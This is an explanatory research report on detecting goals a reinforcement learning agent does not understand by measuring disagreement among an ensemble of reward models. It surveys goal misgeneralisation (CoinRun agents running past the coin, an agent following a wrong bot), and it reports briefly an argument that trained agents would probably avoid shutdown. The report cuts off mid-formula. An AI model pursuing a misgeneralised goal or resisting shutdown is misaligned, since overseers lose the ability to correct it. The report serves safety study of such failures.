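# Using disagreement between learned reward functions to detect goals a reinforcement learning agent does not understand

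## Reward models, goals and two kinds of misgeneralisation

Disagreement between learned reward functions is a proposed warning sign that an AI agent has received a goal unlike any it met in training. Engineers use the same data to separately train several reward models, which are neural networks that score how well an outcome meets a goal. The set of models is an *ensemble*, and each model is a *member*. When a new goal arrives, every member scores the same possible outcomes under that goal. If the scores agree, the agent goes ahead. If they diverge past a set threshold, the agent stops before acting so that a person can review the case. This warning is called a *flag*.

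Parts of the idea go back to at least 2018, when Leike, Krueger and colleagues suggested in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that an agent could defer to a human when its reward model is very uncertain. They named ensembles as a strong baseline for estimating that uncertainty. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) briefly suggested that tracking disagreement in an ensemble of reward models might help to catch an agent that is over-exploiting its reward. No published study appears to have tested the whole detector by giving an agent an unfamiliar goal and checking whether the detector flags it. The evidence comes from related methods, such as ensembles of reward models that score a language model's answers, or ensembles of the networks that choose an agent's actions.

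### Reward functions and reward models

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The part of the agent that chooses actions is the *policy*, and the rule that produces the rewards is the *reward function*.

In a video game, a programmer can write the reward function in one line, such as ten points for the coin and nothing for anything else. Nobody knows how to write that line for "a helpful answer", so researchers train a network, called the reward model, to predict the reward from examples or human judgements. Leike and colleagues describe this as learning the "What?" separately from the "How?". The reward model learns what to achieve, the policy learns how to achieve it, and either can go wrong while the other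 is fine.

For language models the usual training data are comparisons, because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard recipe, which rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. A person reads a prompt *x* and two responses, and prefers the winner *y_w* to the loser *y_l*. The model assumes that each response has a hidden quality *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the chance of this choice depends only on the gap between the two qualities:

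$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a three-point gap gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log σ(*r*(*x*, *y_w*) − *r*(*x*, *y_l*)) over the dataset, where *y_w* is the option chosen for input *x* and *y_l* is the one rejected.

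As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can only determine differences in reward. Adding five to every score fits the data equally well. Each prompt can even have its own offset, since people only compare responses to the same prompt. So if one ensemble member gives a response a 7 and another gives it a 2, that gap alone doesn't show that they disagree, because they may differ only in offset. The data also constrain the scores only near the comparisons that people made. Far from those, the score depends on how the particular network extrapolates.

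### The goal as an input

A reward model for one fixed task needs only the outcome as input. To check an unfamiliar goal, the model needs the goal as input too. Such a *goal-conditioned reward model*, written r(outcome, goal), must be able to give the same outcome different scores under different goals. For example, a half-open drawer is progress if the instruction was to open it. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys robotics models, most of which take the goal in words, while others take a picture or a demonstration. Zhang, Wu and colleagues warn that words can leave out the physical details of a task, and that this problem grows as tasks get longer.

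*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) gives the simplest mathematical form of a goal-based reward, which is 1 if the outcome lies within a small distance ε of the goal and 0 otherwise. Choosing the distance is difficult because nearly everything that can go wrong with an unfamiliar goal depends on which outcomes count as close to it.

This report uses two examples throughout. The first is a grid world, a small board of squares with coloured blocks on it, from *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018). An agent receives instructions such as putting a red circle above a blue square. The reward model takes the instruction and a picture of the board, and outputs the probability that the board satisfies the instruction. A goal here is the set of all boards that would count as success.

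Even on a toy board, what belongs in that set is debatable. For example, a block in the top-right corner might or might not count as "above" a block in the bottom-left. Bahdanau and colleagues decided, arbitrarily by their own account, that "above" meant the square immediately above, and the reward model had to infer this from examples.

In the other case, the goal is a prompt to a language model and the outcome is the response, so the *r*(*x*, *y*) of the Bradley–Terry formula is already a goal-conditioned reward, with its arguments in the other order. Suppose the training comparisons cover ordinary letters and legal documents, and a user asks for a condolence letter in the form of a court filing. Two reward models could both fit every comparison in the dataset, yet one might score responses to this request mainly on warmth and the other mainly on legal form.

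### What exactly is unfamiliar

Researchers call an input *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it is unlike the training data. The term covers three things that have different consequences for this detector.

The situation can be new while the goal stays the same, as when the grid has a different layout or a robot's camera has moved. The outcome can also be new, such as a response in a style that no annotator ever compared, perhaps because the policy has drifted during training. Finally, the goal itself can be new, which is the case the detector is meant to identify.

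Language-model research draws a slightly different distinction. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) separates "prompt shift" from "response shift", and *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tests reward models under each shift separately and under both together. Neither kind of shift isolates a change in goal, because a prompt combines the task and its material in one string. For example, asking a model that has only summarised news to summarise a medical record applies an old goal to a new situation, but it would still count as prompt shift.

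The two kinds of misgeneralisation are easier to separate in robotics. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) tests a reward model on reworded goal descriptions, on new tasks and on the move from simulation to real hardware. The rewordings describe familiar goals, and the hardware is a new situation. Only the new tasks, such as closing a drawer after training only on opening one, are unfamiliar goals. An ensemble that does well on one of these tests may be useless on another, so anyone told that an ensemble "detects unfamiliar inputs" should ask which kind.

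Here, "the agent does not understand the goal" means that the training data do not determine which outcomes satisfy the goal. This can be checked by comparing all the reward models of a given type that fit the training data equally well. If any two of them disagree about which outcomes satisfy the new goal, it is an OOD goal in the sense used here. For instance, if the red circle touches the blue square in every success in the dataset, the data leave open whether a circle two squares higher would also count. In practice nobody can enumerate all the models that fit, so an ensemble serves as a small sample of them.

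### Wrong scores, wrong pursuits and plain incompetence

*Reward misgeneralisation* occurs when a reward model that was right on its training data gives wrong scores on new inputs. A policy that does well by those scores then does the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues class this as a fundamental problem of learning from human feedback, since it can happen even with perfectly labelled data. Many reward functions fit the same feedback, even in the limit of infinite data.

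*Goal misgeneralisation* is a failure of the policy, and it can happen even when every training reward was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for an agent trained on a reward *R* and then placed in a changed environment. The agent misgeneralises if it earns low reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They call *R* the intended objective and the reward the agent appears to optimise the behavioural objective.

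Langosco and colleagues make "appears to optimize" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path. The path came either from something pursuing a reward or from a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to actions. The path's probability under each explanation is averaged over many candidate rewards or rules. If the path is more probable under the pursuit explanation and the true reward is low, the case counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of goal pursuit for a path that headed competently for the wrong square, and 0.07 for one where the agent got lost. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over objectives is hard to choose. The definition also doesn't specify how low the true reward must be.

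In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) drop the requirement that the system learn by reinforcement, but require that it be *capable* of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform well there. This rules out agents that look purposeful only because they cannot do the intended task.

Their running example shows how this differs from lost competence. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and during training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it, steering skilfully around obstacles but accumulating negative reward. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the edge of the map, with a score near zero. The agent following the wrong bot scored much lower than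 that, even though it would seem to an onlooker to be working properly.

An ensemble of reward models directly addresses reward misgeneralisation. It helps with goal misgeneralisation only where the ambiguity that misled the policy is also present in the reward models' training data, which is not guaranteed. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained on short episodes full of monsters learned to gather shields, and kept gathering them at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. The training rewards were enough to distinguish the two goals, because the agent received reward for apples but never for shields. Reward models trained on those episodes could all correctly predict no reward for collecting a shield, so the ensemble would show no disagreement while the policy kept collecting them.

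### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right, against a wall, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still navigated the levels competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end.

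The reward function was correct. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralisation, and more randomness reduced it further. The coin still had some influence on the original agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it.

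The agent in the paper had two outputs, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that predicted future reward. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and passed through every time, still heading right, although the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned something like "reach the wall", while the reward had been for the coin. The actor and critic shared most of their network and learned from the same play, and their goals were indistinguishable in ordinary levels.

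CoinRun shows that training data can leave an objective ambiguous without anyone noticing, but not that a set of reward models would have detected the ambiguity. The actor and critic have different functions, so this is not an ensemble result. The agent also never received a goal as an input, so the situation was unfamiliar rather than the goal.

Later research has made behaviour look like an even poorer guide. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, then offered them pairs drawn from 24 objects, many of them new. The agents had fairly consistent preferences. A single score for each object was enough to predict which of two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Colour mattered more in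 a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Neither training set established which feature should matter more, but the agents in both studies acted as if it had. Their preferences came from quirks of the networks and the set-up.

### Missing knowledge and plain randomness

A reward model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains, comes from randomness in the thing being predicted. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of information.

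In preference data, the randomness comes mostly from people disagreeing. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three well-known projects, between pairs of annotators or between annotators and researchers. If people split evenly over two summaries, a perfect reward model would give them equal scores and predict 50%, and so would every other good model. On an unfamiliar prompt, however, one ensemble member might give the first response a 95% chance of being preferred while another gives it 5%. The average is again 50%, but the members disagree, and the detector should react to that disagreement. These two cases can't be told apart from a single model's prediction of 50%.

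The textbook test is that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, and *JUCAL* (2026) puts it in roughly those terms. Whether more data helps, however, depends on where it comes from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce. In its constructed example, uncertainty about a hidden fact stays at log 2, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, however much data arrives from the usual source, but one observation from elsewhere removes it completely. The ambiguity in CoinRun is clearly of the second kind, because another million levels with the coin against the wall wouldn't show whether the goal is the coin or the right-hand end. Many unfamiliar goals are probably ambiguous in the same way. A few examples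 that distinguish the competing interpretations can help, as the 2% of odd levels did.

The line between the two uncertainties also depends on what information the model is given. Suppose annotators split over the condolence letter because half of them are lawyers. For a reward model given only the text, the split is noise, but the model could learn to predict much of it if it were also given each annotator's profession.

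## Why disagreement reveals what training left undetermined

Training data rarely single out one reward function, because different reward functions can generate exactly the same data (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). If two reward functions lead an expert to behave identically, no number of demonstrations by that expert can distinguish them.

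Some of this ambiguity is harmless. We can add a bonus for entering each situation, and a matching penalty for leaving it, to any reward function without changing the best way to behave. This is called *potential shaping*. The added term is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, Φ is the bonus attached to a situation and γ is the discount on later reward. Two reward models that differ only by shaping can disagree about the reward at nearly every step and still imply the same best behaviour.

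Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether ambiguity about the reward function is harmless. Let *f*(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and *g*(R) whatever someone wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient for computing *g*(R) if any two reward functions with *f*(R₁) = *f*(R₂) also have *g*(R₁) = *g*(R₂). For the detector, *g*(R) is how R classifies a new case, for example whether a particular board satisfies a particular instruction.

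When the test fails, the reward functions can disagree by any amount. Suppose that pressing a button leads to room A or room B with equal chance, and the data determine only the average reward for pressing it, which is 1. A reward of 1 for each room fits the data, and so does a reward of 101 for A and −99 for B. If the button later leads only to B, the first reward function gives 1 for pressing it and the second gives −99. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that, with data of this kind, the learned reward can take any value wherever the environment's behaviour has changed.

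When feedback compares two paths, it rules out every reward function that ranks them the other way. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the remaining functions the *feasible set*. The older and more general name is the *version space*. *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) defines the *disagreement region* of a version space as the set of inputs on which at least two of its functions differ. An OOD goal is one that puts some outcomes in that region.

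### Two propositions

Let *V* be the set of reward functions that fit the training data and that the chosen type of network can represent. All ensemble members belong to *V*. A *case* is an outcome paired with a goal, and each reward function gives a verdict on it, such as "satisfies the goal" or "does not". Comparing verdicts instead of raw scores ignores harmless differences, such as those due to shaping. The data *settle* a case if every function in *V* gives it the same verdict.

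*Proposition 1.* If two learned reward functions disagree about a case, the training data do not determine the correct answer, and at least one of the two is wrong.

*Proof.* Both members are in *V*, so *V* contains two functions with different verdicts, and the data do not settle the case. The case has one correct verdict, and two different verdicts cannot both match it. ∎

*Proposition 2.* Suppose all members give the same verdict *v* on a case. (a) The data settle the case exactly when the members *cover V* there, meaning that some member gives each verdict that functions in *V* give. (b) If the members cover *V* there and the true reward function is in *V*, then *v* is correct.

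*Proof.* (a) If the members cover *V*, each function in *V* shares its verdict with some member. Every member gives *v*, so every function in *V* does too. If the members do not cover *V*, some function in *V* gives a verdict that no member gives. That verdict is not *v*, so the data leave the case open. (b) By (a), every function in *V* gives *v*. The true reward function is one of them, so *v* is correct. ∎

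The first proposition holds with only two members, even if the true reward function is not in *V*, but both members must fit the data. A badly trained member can disagree with the others about a case that the data settle. The flag then results from poor training and is not evidence about the goal. The proposition also assumes that the case has a correct verdict, which is doubtful when people would disagree about it.

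The second proposition depends on two conditions that nobody can check directly for a neural network. Coverage fails if the members are too alike, as with ten copies of one network, which give the same output for every input. The other condition fails if the networks cannot represent the true reward function, or if a mislabelled training example has ruled it out. For example, if every candidate in the CoinRun game used only the agent's position as input, they could all treat the right-hand wall as the goal.

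Human preference data inevitably contains mislabelled examples, so even the true reward function would disagree with some labels. A candidate therefore has to count as fitting the data if it makes few mistakes, not only if it makes none. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) makes this change for a toy problem, finding a threshold on a line when some labels are random. Its learner discards only candidates that make many errors, then predicts when all the remaining candidates agree and abstains when they don't.

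### A red door, a blue door and a red window

*If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* (Armstrong, 2020) gives an example simple enough to list the candidate goals. An agent learned to go through a maze to a red door, which was the only red object there, and each episode ended when it arrived. It now faces a maze where the only door is blue and the only red object is a window. The agent receives no instruction, so the unfamiliar part is the situation itself.

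Armstrong lists six reward functions that fit the training. Three give reward for reaching something, and three give reward for every turn spent beside it. Training could not distinguish reaching from staying because the episode always ended at the door. If each reward is worth one unit, the six functions give the following scores in the new maze.

| Candidate | Arriving at the blue door | Arriving at the red window | Each further turn at the blue door | Each further turn at the red window |
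|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a red door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach a door | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach a red object | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay beside a red door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay beside a door | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay beside a red object | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An ensemble of "reach a door" and "reach a red object" would disagree about both arrivals, so by Proposition 1 training left the matter open. An ensemble of the two red-door candidates would give zero to everything and raise no flag. Its agreement doesn't prove that training settled the matter, because the ensemble covers only two of the six candidates. Of the 15 possible pairs, 12 differ over the arrivals, and 14 differ once further turns count as well. So whether a flag appears depends on both the ensemble's members and the outcomes they score.

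Armstrong's agent has no detector and has to act. The maze has no red door, which rules out the two red-door candidates, so the agent visits both the blue door and the window, in an order that depends on the layout and each candidate's probability. If the episode still hasn't ended, only the "stay" candidates matter, so the agent stands by the door or the window forever. Armstrong adds that an agent able to ask for clarification should do so, even at some loss.

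If the new maze also contained a red door, the candidates would still disagree about the window, but walking to the red door would earn reward under all six. The ambiguity might then be harmless by Skalse and colleagues' test, and a detector that stopped the agent at any disagreement would do so unnecessarily.

### From choosing questions to recognising ambiguous goals

The use of disagreement goes back to a method for choosing which examples to label. In 1992 Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee*, proposed training a committee of learners on the same data and asking the teacher about an input on which half the committee answers yes and half no. An input divides the version space into a part with volume V⁺ that answers yes and a part with volume V⁻ that answers no. With V = V⁺ + V⁻ and every surviving hypothesis equally likely, the expected information from the teacher's answer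 is

$$I = -\frac{V^+}{V}\log_2\frac{V^+}{V} - \frac{V^-}{V}\log_2\frac{V^-}{V}$$

This reaches its maximum of one bit when the two parts have equal volume. Nobody can measure these volumes for a realistic model, so the committee's split serves as an estimate.

Their simplest case is the high-low game, in which the learner has to find a hidden number between 0 and 1. After some questions, the number must lie between the largest guess known to be too low and the smallest known to be too high. All committee members answer correctly for guesses outside that interval, so only guesses inside it remain open. Halving the interval gains a full bit of information per question, while random guesses increasingly land outside it, where they provide no information. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, later proved that if even a two-member committee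 keeps gaining at least some fixed amount of information per question, its error falls exponentially.

A small committee can also miss an ambiguity in the game. Two members drawn at random disagree half the time about a guess at the midpoint of the interval. A guess only 5% of the way into the interval is just as unsettled in the sense of Proposition 1, but two random members disagree about it only 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95).

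Query by committee uses disagreement to learn faster. Using disagreement to avoid mistakes requires a learner that can decline to answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out the theory of such learners, known as KWIK learners after the title. In one of its examples, an agent travels along edges whose cost is an unknown weighted sum of three features. The agent has learned that an edge with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An edge with features [0, 1, 1] must then cost 2 under any weights that fit these costs. The cost of an edge with features [0, 0, 1] is still undetermined, because weights of [1, 1, 1] and [1, 2, 0] both fit, but the first gives a cost of 1 and the second a cost of 0.

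An agent that adopted only the natural fit, [1, 1, 1], would estimate the penalties for its three routes as 14, 13 and 14. It would always take the second route and never discover that the first has a true penalty of 12. A second model with the other weights would have given different estimates, immediately revealing that training had left the weights undetermined.

For a finite list of hypotheses and noise-free answers, their algorithm applies the two propositions directly. If all the remaining hypotheses agree, it outputs their shared prediction. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", receives the right answer and deletes every hypothesis that predicted something else. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so a list of *n* hypotheses can lead to at most *n* − 1 of them. This guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be on the initial list.

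*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) brought this line of work to AI safety as *inductive ambiguity identification*, the problem of getting a system to notice when its training data don't determine an answer and to consult a person. The paper illustrates the problem with an old parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunny weather and all the American ones in cloudy weather, so the network learned to detect brightness instead. A learner that kept both "tank type" and "brightness" as hypotheses would have stopped to ask about a bright picture of an American tank, because the two hypotheses classify it differently.

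Taylor and colleagues noted that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as short lists or linear functions of a few variables. They also suggested that a system might represent ambiguity with one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions, rather than with competing hypotheses. An ensemble of neural networks still uses competing hypotheses, but it contains only a few of them instead of the full list, so it loses the guarantee.

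Even with the full list, abstaining wherever the data don't determine the answer would be unusable for flexible models. Kalai and Kanade (2021) warn in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that this can mean abstaining on every test case, including cases just like the training ones. A network flexible enough to fit any labels can fit the training data and still assign either label to any new case. Kalai and Kanade's own rule assigns a loss of α to each abstention and chooses where to abstain so as to minimise the worst total loss that any hypothesis consistent with the training data could cause. If 10% of test cases come from a region the training data didn't cover, the expected loss is at most about 0.1α, plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. The rule needs to see a batch of test cases in advance, which a detector facing a single new goal doesn't have.

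Turchin's informal proposal, *Running many AI variants to find correct goal generalization*, is the closest earlier work to a detector for unfamiliar goals. In its example, someone who wants bowling balls cleared from a room tells several slightly different AIs to remove all spherical objects. Two propose removing balls, a third would also remove lamps, and a fourth would also remove human heads. Turchin expects correct interpretations to agree and wrong ones to differ, much as broken calculators give different wrong answers. The goal itself is ambiguous here, but the example is imagined, and the ensemble consists of whole agents rather than learned reward functions.

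Proposition 1 supports only part of this. The four AIs gave three different answers, so at least two are wrong, but that gives no reason to prefer the most common answer. Turchin concedes that AIs can also converge on a wrong interpretation, and suggests randomising their starting parameters and wording the request in several ways. If the answers form two clusters, Turchin considers the request itself ambiguous and would ask the AIs why they differ.

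Krakovna and Kramar (2023) apply the same reasoning to what an agent has learned to pursue. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, they define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action was the best one in every situation it visited. In CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. Rewards in unvisited situations can take any value, so a reward function stays in the set when those rewards are shuffled among those situations. Krakovna and Kramar use this to argue, under some simplifying assumptions, that an agent whose goal is drawn at random from the set will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

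Their set depends on behaviour, so it is generally wider than *V*. For the shield-gathering agent of Shah and colleagues, it could include a goal of collecting shields, which the rewards themselves ruled out.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define a training environment as having *goal-environment ambiguity* between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every condition that occurs in training. Suppose an environment has this ambiguity and, under some new condition, every policy that is optimal for the second objective does very badly on the first. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method can produce any agent that is optimal in training, it can produce one that competently pursues the second objective, though they do not prove how likely this is.

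In their example, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct from labels that a human engineer supplies, all of which are right. The agent might learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Reward models trained on those labels could disagree in the same way. Their disagreement would correctly flag such code, but the engineer who then reviewed it would be unable to resolve the disagreement.

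### Members as samples from a posterior

The propositions treat every function in *V* alike, however contrived it is. The Bayesian reading adds weights. It starts from a *prior* p(*r*), which gives the probability of each reward function before any data, and updates it on the data *D* to a *posterior*:

$$p(r \mid D) \propto p(D \mid r)\, p(r)$$

If ensemble members are independent random draws from the posterior, the share that produce a given verdict estimates the probability of that verdict. Strange but possible reward functions then cause few flags because they are rarely drawn, which answers Kalai and Kanade's worry. Lazzati and Metelli deliberately avoid weighting reward functions by probability and plan for the worst one in the feasible set.

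Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built a robot that reasons in this way. Its designer wrote a reward for reaching a target over dirt and grass. The robot later met lava, which appeared on none of the training maps, so the unfamiliar thing was again the situation. The robot treated the written reward as evidence about the designer's intentions, and treated reward functions as equally likely if they would have led to similar behaviour on those maps. It planned cautiously and went round the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally drove straight through.

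The training maps contained no information about lava, so the robot's uncertainty about it came entirely from the prior. If the prior had allowed only lava rewards close to zero, samples from the posterior would have agreed and the robot would have kept going. Taylor and colleagues similarly note that, in the tank example, a Bayesian classifier becomes uncertain in the right place only if it has a variable for how much light levels matter. Armstrong also requires the ideal reward function to be among the candidates, with no penalty to its probability.

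The formula for p(*D* | *r*) must also describe how people actually give feedback. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue that an ensemble's spread is useful only if it tracks epistemic uncertainty, and that ordinary Bradley–Terry training makes it less accurate by recording a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label.

Seung and colleagues drew their committee members at random from the version space, but separately trained neural networks are not random draws, since each is just where one training run stopped. *UBP2* (2026), a planning method that uses ensembles of reward models, describes its members only as approximate samples from a posterior or something like one. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared an ensemble of five separately trained reward models with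 methods that learn an explicit posterior and can draw any number of samples from it. One of those methods, PreferenceEKF, predicted held-out preferences better than the ensemble even when it was also limited to five samples, so its advantage did not come only from using more samples. The comparison did not involve unfamiliar goals, but it gives some reason to doubt that separate training runs represent the posterior well.

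Small ensembles also give noisy estimates. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the estimated variance of the reward has a typical relative error of about 71%. The chance of missing an interpretation altogether is more worrying for the detector. If another interpretation of the goal has 10% of the posterior probability, the chance that none of five independent draws includes it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 29 independent members, and more if their errors are correlated.

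## How to build an ensemble whose members can disagree

The figure of 29 members was based on the assumption that each was an independent draw. In practice the members share training data, an architecture and often most of their weights. Adding members won't help if they all share a blind spot, so it matters which parts can differ between them. These are the usual options for an ensemble of ten.

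| Source of difference | What members share | What can differ | Cost of ten members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | Data and architecture | Starting weights, order of examples | Ten training runs and ten networks |
| Resampled data | Architecture and much of the data | Also which examples each member sees | The same |
| Output heads on one frozen network | Everything except the last layer or two | How each head weighs the same features | One network and ten small add-ons |
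| Low-rank adapters on one network | The original weights | Small corrections throughout the network | One network and ten larger add-ons |
| Separately pretrained models | Preference data | The features themselves | Ten pretraining runs, or ten existing models |

### Random seeds and resampled data

The simplest method is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. The training loss of a neural network typically has many local minima, so different starting points lead to different solutions. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) showed that this works well as a measure of uncertainty. Its method trains five networks by default, each on the whole dataset in its own random order, and averages their predicted probabilities.

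In one test, an ensemble of image classifiers trained on handwritten digits had to classify letters. Its predictions on the letters became more uncertain as it gained members. The members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. The test used unfamiliar images rather than unfamiliar goals, but the letter I shows how separately trained networks can all make the same mistake.

Resampling gives each member a different version of the dataset. The standard method, the *bootstrap*, draws *N* examples from a dataset of *N*, with repeats allowed. The chance that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, or about 37% for large *N*, so each member is trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse, because random starts already provided variety and the networks needed the data that resampling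 left out. They recommend resampling for models whose training has a single best solution, since those models reach the same solution from every random start.

Resampling can reveal that a conclusion depends on only a few examples. Suppose three training boards show that a circle two squares above the blue square also counts as "above". A bootstrap sample omits all three about 5% of the time, so in an ensemble of ten there is about a 40% chance that at least one member is trained without them. But resampling can't add evidence that the dataset lacks. In CoinRun, every resample would still have the coin against the right-hand wall.

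### Members that share a pretrained network

Training ten small networks for a grid world takes little computation. *POETS* (2026), which builds ensembles of policies, says that fully independent networks are impractical for language models because *n* members need *n* times the memory and computation of one. Reward models for language therefore usually start from the same *pretrained* model, a network that has already learned from a large body of text.

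Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested an ensemble made from copies of one pretrained language model. They gave each copy a new, randomly initialized last layer and trained all of its layers on human comparisons of summaries. For each copy, they dropped a random half of the comparisons and counted the rest double.

The researchers first used the ensemble to choose which comparisons people should label, as in query by committee. The method could pick 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000, all between summaries of Reddit posts. Picking the comparisons on which the ensemble's members disagreed most worked no better than picking at random, although a similar method had often helped in simulated robotics and Atari games.

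The failure might have come from the selection rule or from a dataset whose examples were all about equally useful. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained a separate reward model on all the human data and used its predictions to generate new labels. This gave them the exact probability behind every label, so they could calculate each ensemble's true error. They ranked comparisons by the members' disagreement and by this error, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. It was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the best result they found, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Resampling improved the correlation slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

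Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all began as the same language model. In their view, a reward model has to stay close to the pretrained model to benefit from pretraining, but this also keeps the members similar to one another. They suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead, an approach that Eisenstein and colleagues later found better than varying only the fine-tuning seed. Gleave and Irving's experiment covered only summarisation, so it did not test unfamiliar goals. Still, an ensemble that is poor at detecting its errors on familiar goals seems unlikely to be good at detecting unfamiliar goals.

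More recent ensembles mostly share even more of the network between members. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ways to build a ten-member ensemble from a model with two billion parameters. Ten separate reward models would take about 90 GB of storage. They trained one reward model, froze its body and gave it ten output *heads*, each of which converts the same 2,048 internal features into a score. This took 9.34 GB and left only 20,480 numbers to train. The first model took 51 hours to train on four GPUs, and the heads took another seven.

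On four sets of benchmark prompts, the variance of the heads' scores for the better response averaged more than 4, a typical spread of about two points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-point gap between two responses means that the higher-scoring one is preferred 88% of the time. Some of the spread could have come from harmless offsets, but Banerjee and colleagues found that the heads also disagreed substantially about the size of the gap between the better and worse responses.

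It is less clear what this disagreement means, because much of it is probably left over from the heads' random starting weights. When a head is a single linear layer on frozen features, its training has essentially one best solution, so ten such heads trained to completion on the same data should end up nearly identical, even from different random starts. These heads, however, trained for only half a pass through the data. They also disagreed about ordinary chat prompts, which a detector should not flag.

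*RewardUQ* (2026) makes deliberate use of those leftovers. Its heads are small networks with more than one layer, and it adds two penalties to each member's ordinary preference loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\left\lVert \theta^{(k)} - \theta^{(k)}_{\text{init}} \right\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \big(r_k(x,y_w) + r_k(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

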